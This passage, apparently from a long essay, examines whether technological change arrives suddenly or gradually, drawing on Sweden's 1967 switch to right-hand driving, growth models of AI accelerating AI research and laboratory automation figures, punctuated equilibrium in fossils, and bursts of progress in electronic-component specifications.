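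Concentrated money works differently, because it can improve the technology itself. Suppose ten projects each need 100 units of funding, and 100 units are available each year. If the money is split equally, all ten finish in year 10. If the projects are funded one at a time, the first finishes after a year, and all ten are still complete by year 10. Concentrating money can therefore bring the first success forward by many years, even when the technology has no threshold. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and the Atlantic telegraph both involved heavy spending on one goal.

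Farmer and colleagues make this argument for clean energy, saying that too much diversification means nothing makes much progress. The price of solar modules had fallen more than 6,000-fold since 1956. Fossil fuels received far more investment and subsidy, but their costs stayed within a factor of ten for a century, and nuclear power cost at least as much as it had sixty years earlier. The effect of spending therefore depends heavily on the technology. Even solar prices fell steadily, by about 10% a year since 1990, which halves them about every seven years. Any sudden change would be in how widely solar is used, once it becomes cheaper than the alternatives.

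### Sweden changes sides

Sweden's change to driving on the right is an unusually clean example of a switch made by order. At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, the whole country, with 8 million people and 2 million vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Baldwin (1968), an American highway official, reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that traffic stopped for only five hours in most of the country. The longest stop, in Stockholm, lasted 28 hours.

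Driving is an extreme version of the worked example, because driving on the same side as everyone else matters far more than which side it is. The tipping point is therefore close to 50%. A committed minority cannot start the change, since a road where 40% of cars keep right is much worse than one where all cars keep to the same side. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament ordered the change in May 1963 by a majority of almost six to one, partly because all of Sweden's neighbours drove on the right and cross-border traffic was growing.

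The overnight switch took more than four years of preparation. A national commission of six people ran the work with two advisory groups of ten and a staff divided among tasks such as vehicles, roads and public information. Workers put up new signs in advance and covered them, and they painted white lines for the new system beside the yellow lines for the old one. Baldwin estimates that they replaced or installed 220,000 signs, while BBC Worklife's *A ‘Thrilling’ Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight* (2018) gives the number as 360,000.

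Buses were the hardest part because their doors opened on the left. Operators rebuilt about 3,500 and bought about 4,000 new ones, of which 1,500 had doors on both sides and could run under either rule. Like the converter in the worked example, the buses with doors on both sides let part of the system change early while staying compatible with the rest. Most cars needed little work because their steering wheels were already on the left, which suits driving on the right.

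In simulated driving experiments, people who practised on the right and then returned to the left made more mistakes than people who had never practised, so the planners decided against training drivers beforehand. Habits changed more slowly than traffic did. The average driver lapsed into a left-hand habit at least once. Nearly two months after the switch, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way before crossing as under the old rule.

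Delay had also made the switch more expensive. The estimated cost rose from 16 million kronor for a change in 1943 to 215 million for one in 1959, and BBC Worklife gives the final cost as 628 million. Inflation presumably explains some of this, but the country also had far more vehicles, signs and junctions to convert. The old arrangement became harder to leave as more people built around it. Neither side of the road was improving, unlike the new technology in the worked example, which steadily lowers the barrier as it improves.

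In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, most changes stay local because the links between modules do not transmit them. An order from the top can bypass those links and reach every module directly, but it requires an authority that all the modules obey and time for each to get ready. Some ordered changes can also happen gradually. Sweden's switch to digital television took from 2004 to 2008 and affected just over 4 million households, according to the final report of the country's Digital TV Commission. Neighbours could safely use different kinds of television, so there was less need for everyone to change together.

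Sweden's switch to driving on the right was sudden by some measures and gradual by others. All cars moved to the right in one morning, but the number of buses with doors on the right had been rising for years. The public knew about the switch more than three years ahead, and it gave cars no new capabilities.

### Finding the sensitive points in advance

Sweden's planners moved everyone, so they did not have to find a tipping point. People running a campaign that can move only some of the population need to know how many are enough, or where a small effort will have a large effect. Farmer and colleagues call such places sensitive intervention points, and argue that researchers should look for them systematically by asking whether a system has a critical threshold, how close the system is to it, and what would amplify a first push.

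Farmer and colleagues present this as a research programme and do not show that anyone can do it reliably. One of their examples is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which a small group drafted and Parliament passed almost unanimously while the parties briefly agreed. They acknowledge that all their examples came about without any explicit analysis of complex systems. The school climate strikes were still under way when they wrote, and they could only list what one would need to know about them, such as whether public opinion was near a critical point.

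Among the studies cited, the closest to a practical test concerned bullying in schools. Researchers identified students whom others looked to for cues about behaviour, recruited them, and used them to change what students at their schools considered normal. This shows that people can choose where to intervene by first studying a network, which is a more modest achievement than predicting how large a push will make a whole society switch.

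*Sensitive intervention points* (Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a method for ranking interventions by their likely impact, risks and how easy they are to carry out. Under this method, investment in clean technologies with consistently falling costs looked promising. Such a ranking helps a government decide what to try, but only trying the interventions could show whether the supposed sensitive points were real.

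The data needed to locate a threshold also tend to arrive late. The formula in the worked example requires an estimate of how much people value a technology being in common use. Alvarez and colleagues could estimate this for SINPE because they had years of transactions to study, but by then most adults in Costa Rica had already joined.

### What this means for AI

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers and offers it over the internet can replace it overnight for all users at the same time. Nobody has to install anything or wait for others to switch. As in Sweden, preparing for the change takes much longer than making it. Users may see a sudden improvement even if the developer's internal versions have been getting better week by week.

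Organisations are more like the Swedish bus fleet. A hospital that wants an AI system to handle referrals has to change its procedures, check the results and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and the clinics that send the referrals may have to change too. Adoption needs no critical mass when one worker can benefit without others adopting AI too, but when several organisations have to change together, the barrier can be high, and they may keep the old way of working for years after AI has become better at the task.

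If so, unused ability will accumulate, as it did in the worked example. A new law or a common technical standard could then lead many firms to switch within a year, and output could jump even without a sudden improvement in the models. People could have measured the models' abilities beforehand, so the surprise would be how quickly the economy came to depend on them.

Human decisions can also stop an activity quickly. A company that trains AI models on its own computers can halt a training run with a single order. Stopping is easier than switching. Sweden could clear its roads in an hour, but it needed four years of preparation to move traffic to the other side.

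A pause across the whole industry would be harder. Each developer might be willing to stop only if enough of its competitors did, like the people in Granovetter's crowd. One company's decision to stop could then lead all the others to stop, or none of them, and which of these happens might depend on a single competitor's threshold.

Models of adoption explain how use can jump, but they take the improvement of the technology as given, so they offer no reason to expect a jump in what AI can do. A jump in use can still affect later progress, because customers' money pays for more computers and research. Farmer and colleagues describe such a loop in solar power, where more installations lower the cost, which leads to further installations. In AI the loop could be more direct, since people can use AI for AI research.

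## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps with AI research, each improvement can speed up the next, and progress itself might have a threshold. Many models of this loop draw on an analogy from Turing (1950), who compared minds to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few could turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, but admitted the analogy was not a convincing argument.

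In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, described a chain reaction among machines, whereas Turing's was among the ideas in one mind. Von Neumann's threshold had also concerned machines that build machines, but Good's machines build more intelligent ones. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

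This conclusion needs another assumption, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If the first successor is 10% better, the second 5% better, and every later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The needed assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that if designers become more intelligent by some amount, the systems they can design do too.

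### The multiplication factor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on investment. He began with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, produced in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A pile that starts with a million neutrons has about 43 after a thousand generations if k is 0.99, but about 21 billion if k is 1.01.

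The value of k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation takes. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, and his team pulled out a control rod in careful steps.

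Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he pointed out that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. But the two quantities also apply to AI. An AI that improves its own software could reinvest the gains quickly, while one that needs new chip factories would have to wait years, even if the eventual return were the same.

### The simplest growth equation

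The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = aA^p

where A is the level of AI technology, a sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly the present level affects further progress. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so growth is exponential. When p is below 1, growth slows in proportional terms, although A keeps rising. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite after 1/(a(p − 1)) years if it starts at 1. The table uses a = 0.5.

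| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 | infinite |
| 8 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 | – |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | infinite | – |

In this model A rises continuously, without jumping, even when p is 1.5. At that value, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No real system can do this, because training a model takes time, chips and electricity are limited, and some algorithms have little room left for improvement. Well before year 4, p would fall below 1 or the equation would stop applying.

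The threshold at p = 1 separates different kinds of growth, but someone watching A could easily miss it. After ten years, A is 132 if p = 0.99 and 169 if p = 1.01, and even with p = 1.01, A takes 200 years to diverge. At a fold, by contrast, a tiny change in conditions moves the system to a distant state.

Growth above the threshold can still exceed a forecast. When p is 1.5, A doubles four times in the first three years and four more times in the next nine months. On an exponential trend through the first three years, the last four doublings would take another three years, so the discontinuity is 2.25 years, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. The measured discontinuity would be larger closer to year 4, if the equation still held.

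### If AI did all the research

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published two reports in 2025 on a software intelligence explosion, which is one driven by better software alone, with a fixed stock of computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote one report, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote the other. Both reports assume that AI can do all AI research.

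Their central quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.41. Once efficiency has doubled, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71%, as long as the one before. This is the p = 1.5 case in the table. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much cumulative research, so it takes twice as long as the one before, even with twice as many AI researchers. The threshold between accelerating and slowing progress is r = 1. These figures assume that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work.

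*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r, which fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden give a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers found 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. If r were 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, so growth would accelerate gradually at first.

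All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research and their computing power was growing. Forethought therefore has to assume in its models that AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would get similar returns.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI does only part of the research today, and even this partial loop could become self-sustaining if it were strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition for this and tried to fill in the numbers. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The exponent p in the simple equation is an elasticity, since it measures how yearly progress responds to the level of technology. Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links, whose product must exceed 1:

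return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The paper estimates the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability level, has roughly tripled each year. The staff and experiments devoted to improving it have grown at about the same rate, so the return is about 1. The last link, from algorithmic efficiency to capability, is 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 7 points when algorithmic efficiency triples.

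The researchers found almost no direct evidence on the middle link, so they calculated how strong it would need to be. One extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive (1/6.5, or about 0.15). If algorithms become 10% more efficient, the ECI rises by about 0.6 points. At 15% a point, research effort then rises by nearly 10%, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With a weaker link, progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

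Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. In a survey for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

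This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, covering the whole process of developing a model, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else in the formula changes, this lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But the 9% is probably far too high. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the survey answers and also note that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, in line with an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 60%. This is 3% a point, which is below both thresholds.

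However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If a system needs two algorithms and AI improves only one, progress speeds up until the other uses most of the compute. An algorithm that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in efficiency. In a test on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI might also become very good at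 optimising algorithms while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check, in which case algorithmic progress would accelerate without speeding up the wider economy.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, models progress in capability and efficiency separately instead of combining them in a single number such as A. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a given stock of computers does on those tasks. Tadepalli considers it implausible that enough weak researchers could substitute for one brilliant one in AI research, as a standard growth model assumes, because perhaps no number of first-year students could match a leading scientist.

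Making AI more efficient at the research tasks it can already do cannot by itself sustain explosive growth. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes so efficient that doing them takes no resources. Human researchers then move to the other half, which still limits total output. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, research output at most doubles. With the moderate substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, it rises at most sixfold.

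Greater capability alone cannot sustain acceleration either, because it only spreads the same computers over more tasks. If a company employs a hundred researchers and its computers can do the work of ten more, its total research effort cannot exceed that of 110 researchers, even if AI can do every task. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

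Tadepalli estimates the return to each kind of progress from recent growth rates, again with 1 as the threshold. For efficiency growth, he gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and the other half to three estimates of progress in training. On this average, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research input came with 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold.

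Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then uses 96 tasks that METR timed people doing to estimate how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

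That estimate relies on few long tasks, since only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours and none took more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted his curve to all tasks longer than one hour instead of four, the return would have been about 1.4. If he had also used the slower growth in horizons since 2019, it would have been about 0.9, below the threshold.

To account for this uncertainty, he drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence. The return on efficiency was above 1 in 56% of the draws, and the return on capability was above 1 in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49%, and those draws count as an explosion.

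The 49% figure is how often the conditions hold across the input ranges Tadepalli chose, in a model that leaves out several things that could matter. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result is close to half mainly because the central estimate for efficiency is close to the threshold. The return on efficiency would have been about 1.4 if he had relied only on the falling cost of running models, and 0.1 if he had used the lowest of his four estimates. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulation produces an explosion, more than learning all the other inputs together.

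The figure also does not measure how fast an explosion would be. Any return above 1 counts as an explosion, because A eventually diverges. But at a return of 1.07, in the model's long-run limit, cumulative research has to grow about 20,000-fold before the growth rate doubles. Many of the simulated explosions near the threshold would look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time. However, Tadepalli's model may miss some routes to a faster acceleration, because it never reaches full automation and it counts AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as more efficient.

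### The compute bottleneck

The strongest objection to these models is that a shortage of computing power, or compute, could limit what AI researchers achieve. They need compute to run, test ideas and train new models. In 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers and no additional computers for experiments might have many more ideas than it could test. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow them down.

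Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and the result depended on what they counted. When they used all research compute, the two inputs looked easy to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When they considered only experiments on the scale of the largest models, the estimate was around zero, which means that extra labour is useless without a matching increase in compute. If progress depends on such experiments, automating the researchers would do little to speed it up.

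Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, and the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Past progress may therefore overstate what better algorithms could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100 and algorithmic quality rises from 50 to 1,000, capability only doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000, because compute is now the smaller of the two. If the developer then obtains ten times as much compute, capability rises a hundredfold. A bottleneck could thus prevent a smooth acceleration but make a later jump larger, as in the model of adoption, where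 improvements accumulated unused.

There are several replies to the objection. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute was growing so fast. With a fixed supply of compute, people or AI systems could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. AI that chose experiments better than the best human researchers would also learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives this kind of research judgment a prominent role. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, although building data centres is much slower than changing software.

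None of these replies rules out the possibility that compute would slow an explosion. But they suggest that researchers cannot settle the matter from past data alone, because nobody has yet combined abundant AI labour with a fixed supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They consider this expensive, and suggest that replacing human labour with AI labour could make it cheaper.

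### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but human review had become the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

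In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring the quantities in the models. Its researchers divided the company's model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision.

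In Tadepalli's model, automating 26% of the work could raise total research effort to at most 2.2 times its earlier level, even with unlimited compute to run the AI. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, the limit would be 1.35 times. The comparison is rough, because Claude may also speed up tasks it does not lead. Still, the automated share can grow very quickly without a comparable increase in the pace of research.

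In its Mythos Preview survey, Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain. It estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimating that overall progress would double if all researchers worked about five times as fast, and that a fortyfold speed-up would do much more. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier calculation, an eightfold speed-up would double that effort.

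Part of this disagreement is about what the survey measured. Employees who say that AI makes them four times as productive may be counting tasks they would not otherwise have attempted, or forgetting time spent waiting for experiments. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models could not yet automate the work of its junior researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

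Activity can also rise much faster than results. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI far more useful in research than before, but outsiders can't tell how much progress resulted without knowing the starting share and how much algorithms improved. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the leading companies spend on running AI for research, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. They would need both to estimate how close the feedback loop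 is to its threshold.

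## Punctuated equilibrium in fossils, industries and products

The growth models describe progress that feeds on itself and accelerates smoothly. Punctuated equilibrium, an idea from the study of fossils, is instead a pattern of long quiet periods broken by short bursts of change.

### What Eldredge and Gould claimed

Darwin expected fossils to show one species turning into another in tiny steps. They rarely do, and he blamed the incomplete fossil record. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) that many of the abrupt changes in the record are real.

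Eldredge and Gould started from a theory that most biologists already accepted for living animals. A new species usually forms when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range and adapts to local conditions. Most of the change happens early, while the population is small, and afterwards the species stays much the same. Palaeontologists seldom find the transition, because it involves few animals in a small area. They find the new species once it has spread into its ancestors' territory, where it appears abruptly in the rock.

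Eldredge's example was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite (an extinct sea animal) whose eye lenses form vertical columns. The oldest North American populations had 18 columns, later ones had 17, and the last had 15. In the inland seas, each form replaced the one before without intermediates. Eldredge found populations with varying numbers of columns only in a sea at the edge of the range, around New York, and only for short periods. He concluded that the new forms had evolved there and then spread inland.

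That spread was "instantaneous" only because the rock layers are too coarse to show how long it took. "Rapid" here means thousands of years. Suppose a snail species' shell grows 30% larger over 10,000 one-year generations, then stays the same for five million years until the species dies out. The transition takes up 0.2% of the species' history, but the average change per generation is less than 0.003%. The theory is about the pace of evolution and doesn't require any animal to differ sharply from its parents. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, whose work on isolated populations the theory builds on, as saying that gradualness and evolutionary rate are independent.

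### Where the theory stands in palaeontology

Critics have objected more to the explanation than to the pattern. Eldredge and Gould described species as balanced systems that resist change until a new species splits off. Why Evolution Is True's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) accepts that the pattern may be right but calls the proposed processes "definitively falsified". Later research did not support the idea that the genes of small isolated populations are reorganised wholesale, and natural selection can greatly change a species without splitting it.

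The fossil evidence for the pattern is mixed. Palaeontologists have fitted statistical models to hundreds of fossil sequences, each following a trait such as shell width within one species. Stasis, in which the trait stays stable throughout, fits best in slightly more than a third of them, and a steady trend in one direction fits best in about a tenth. Most of the others look like random walks, in which the trait wanders without a consistent direction, or like mixtures of patterns. Slow, steady change is therefore rare, but stasis doesn't describe most sequences either.

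Part of the dispute over punctuated equilibrium is about definitions. If a trait fluctuates widely but ends up where it began, the theory's defenders count this as stasis, while some critics don't. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, argue that most of today's challenges to the theory come from changing definitions rather than new data.

The claim that change is concentrated around the origin of species is harder to test. Palaeontologists often recognise a new species by its changed shape, so an abrupt change in shape can count as a new species by definition. Gaps in the rocks are another problem, because a trait that drifts at random keeps changing during a gap. As *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024) explains, the trait then appears to jump to anyone who treats the record as complete.

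A clear burst of change can have more than one explanation. *Trophic ecology outweighed intrinsic constraints in shaping skull evolution* (2026) examined meat-eating synapsids (the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives) from the Permian period. Most change occurred near the points where lineages split, as Eldredge and Gould would predict. But natural selection could produce the same pattern by pulling new species in different directions and then holding each one steady.

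Researchers have reported similar patterns in tumours, viruses and simulated evolution. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers who treat punctuated change as only a description or metaphor could repeat the old debates. This risk also applies to studies of technology.

### Breakthroughs and dominant designs

Anderson and Tushman (1990) followed American cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They describe a cycle that begins with a breakthrough, which they call a technological discontinuity. Rival designs then compete in an "era of ferment" until one becomes the standard, or dominant design. Firms make small improvements to it until the next breakthrough.

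Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally emerged after each breakthrough. The standard was less advanced than the best technology of the time and was never the original breakthrough design. Sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The length of the era of ferment and the type of firm that introduced the standard depended on how the breakthrough affected firms' existing skills.

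Anderson and Tushman found that most of the technical progress they observed took place during eras of ferment. This suggests that a burst of progress in an industry is often a period of competition and repeated redesign rather than one leap. However, whether progress was faster during these eras depends on how long they lasted. If they made up 60% of the years and 60% of the progress, the pace would be the same inside and outside them.

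They also use "discontinuity" to mean a kind of innovation, whereas AI Impacts uses it to mean a jump in performance, measured by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. A breakthrough design can start a new cycle without putting performance ten years ahead of its trend.

It is also unclear whether the emergence of a standard causes the slower phase that follows. Firms may turn to small improvements because everyone has settled on one design, or they may settle on a design because the large improvements have run out. Murmann and Frenken (2006) argued that researchers had to resolve several conceptual and empirical problems before they could determine the causal role of dominant designs.

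### An old technology in a new market

Some apparent revolutions involve no breakthrough in the technology. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that the critical event is often the use of an existing technology for a new purpose. He calls this speciation, by analogy with the isolated populations in Eldredge and Gould's theory.

A new market changes what counts as good performance and how much money is available, so a technology can develop into a new form there. That form may later spread to other markets and displace older technologies. Levinthal applies this idea to wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's experiments to modern wireless telephony. Hertz's equipment only had to demonstrate electromagnetic waves across a laboratory. Wireless telegraphy needed a much longer range, for instance to reach ships at sea, and telephony had to carry a voice.

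Suppose a device's performance starts at 60 and improves by 10% a year, and customers in a new market need at least 100. The device reaches 97 in year 5 and 106 in year 6. Sales in that market jump from zero to a large number in year 6, although the device has improved by the same 10% as in every other year. If those customers bring in more money for research, performance may then improve by 20% a year. The jump in use would then be followed by a rate change in performance, with no level jump in the technology.

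Levinthal's account also explains why the same history can look sudden in one place and gradual in another. People in an established industry may see a rival technology arrive fully formed, just as the trilobites with 17 columns appeared in the inland seas, even though people in the market where it developed watched it improve for years. Finding out whether such a technology really improved suddenly requires tracing its performance back through that earlier market.

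### Bursts in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for bursts directly in product specifications. They combined the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into about 1.74 million records of electronic components. A "capability" in their study is one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips or the number of logic cells in a programmable chip.

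For each year, M'Hamdi and Jeong took the value that only the best 1% of products exceeded. The frontier is the best such value up to that year, so it never falls. They counted a rise of more than about 1.26-fold between successive observations as a substantial advance, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

The study examined 29 capabilities in detail. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% for cutoffs from a 1.12-fold to a twofold rise. Across 73 three-year windows that each began with an advance, an average of 79.3% of the improvement in a window, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the first year.

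Most products on sale were far below the frontier. In the typical capability, only 1.46% of product records came within 25% of it. Some capabilities showed no clear bursts of improvement. Memory clock speeds improved more gradually, and the output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly improved.

### How much of the pattern comes from the method

M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their definition of the frontier creates steps. In an invented example, the best technology's performance grows by 8% every year, but the yearly readings vary because different products happen to reach the market.

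| Year | Underlying performance | Reading that year | Frontier (best reading so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 2 | 117 | 105 | 108 |
| 3 | 126 | 138 | 138 |
| 4 | 136 | 130 | 138 |
| 5 | 147 | 137 | 138 |

The frontier rises by 28% in year 3 and then does not change for two years. This counts as a one-year episode because the whole three-year gain comes in the first year, even though the underlying technology improved at a constant pace. Such variation is especially likely when there are few products. M'Hamdi and Jeong accepted years with as few as 40 usable records, for which the top 1% is less than one product.

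Missing years of data can have a similar effect to gaps in the rocks. A capability that grows by 13% a year never passes the 1.26-fold cutoff from one year to the next. But if one year lacks usable data, the next observation shows two years' growth, a 1.28-fold rise, which counts as an advance.

Products also come in discrete sizes. A manufacturer may improve its process every month but release a new part only every few years. Memory capacities usually double from one size to the next, so even the smallest step is far above the cutoff. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that the isolation ratings of optoisolators, which use light to pass signals between circuits, cluster at a few values.

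The three-year windows also favour the first year, because each is chosen to begin with a large gain, while the next two years can have gains of any size or none. In a simple model, each year has an independent 22% chance of an advance of fixed size, and there is no progress in other years. An episode then lasts one year 78% of the time, since that is the chance of no advance in the following year. The first year supplies an average of 80% of the gain in a three-year window. Both figures are almost the same as M'Hamdi and Jeong's, although the model includes no build-up, tipping point or reorganisation.

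Perfectly steady growth would not produce these results, because either every year would count as an advance or none would. The study is evidence that the measured frontier moves unevenly. But randomly timed steps can explain its two main figures, and steady progress with noisy measurements could explain some of the steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that establishing a mechanism of punctuated equilibrium would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

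Their cutoff also doesn't show whether a step exceeds the earlier trend. If a capability has been doubling every three years, a 1.26-fold rise is one year's normal progress. If it has been growing by 2% a year, the same rise over one year puts it almost 11 years ahead of trend, enough for AI Impacts to call it a substantial discontinuity.

### From single attributes to whole systems

A system can improve smoothly even when its parts improve in jumps. Suppose a machine has ten attributes, each of which doubles once every ten years and otherwise stays the same. If overall performance is their geometric mean and a different attribute doubles each year, performance rises by a steady 7% a year. If all ten double in the same year, performance doubles that year. If the weakest attribute instead determines performance and all ten start equal, performance stays flat until the last one doubles.

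Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, similarly argues that technology contributes fairly steadily to the growth of a whole economy, but that methods in a single sector may barely change for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough replaces them. Looking only at total output would hide these upheavals, and studying only one sector might make change across the whole economy seem sudden.

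### What might act as a threshold

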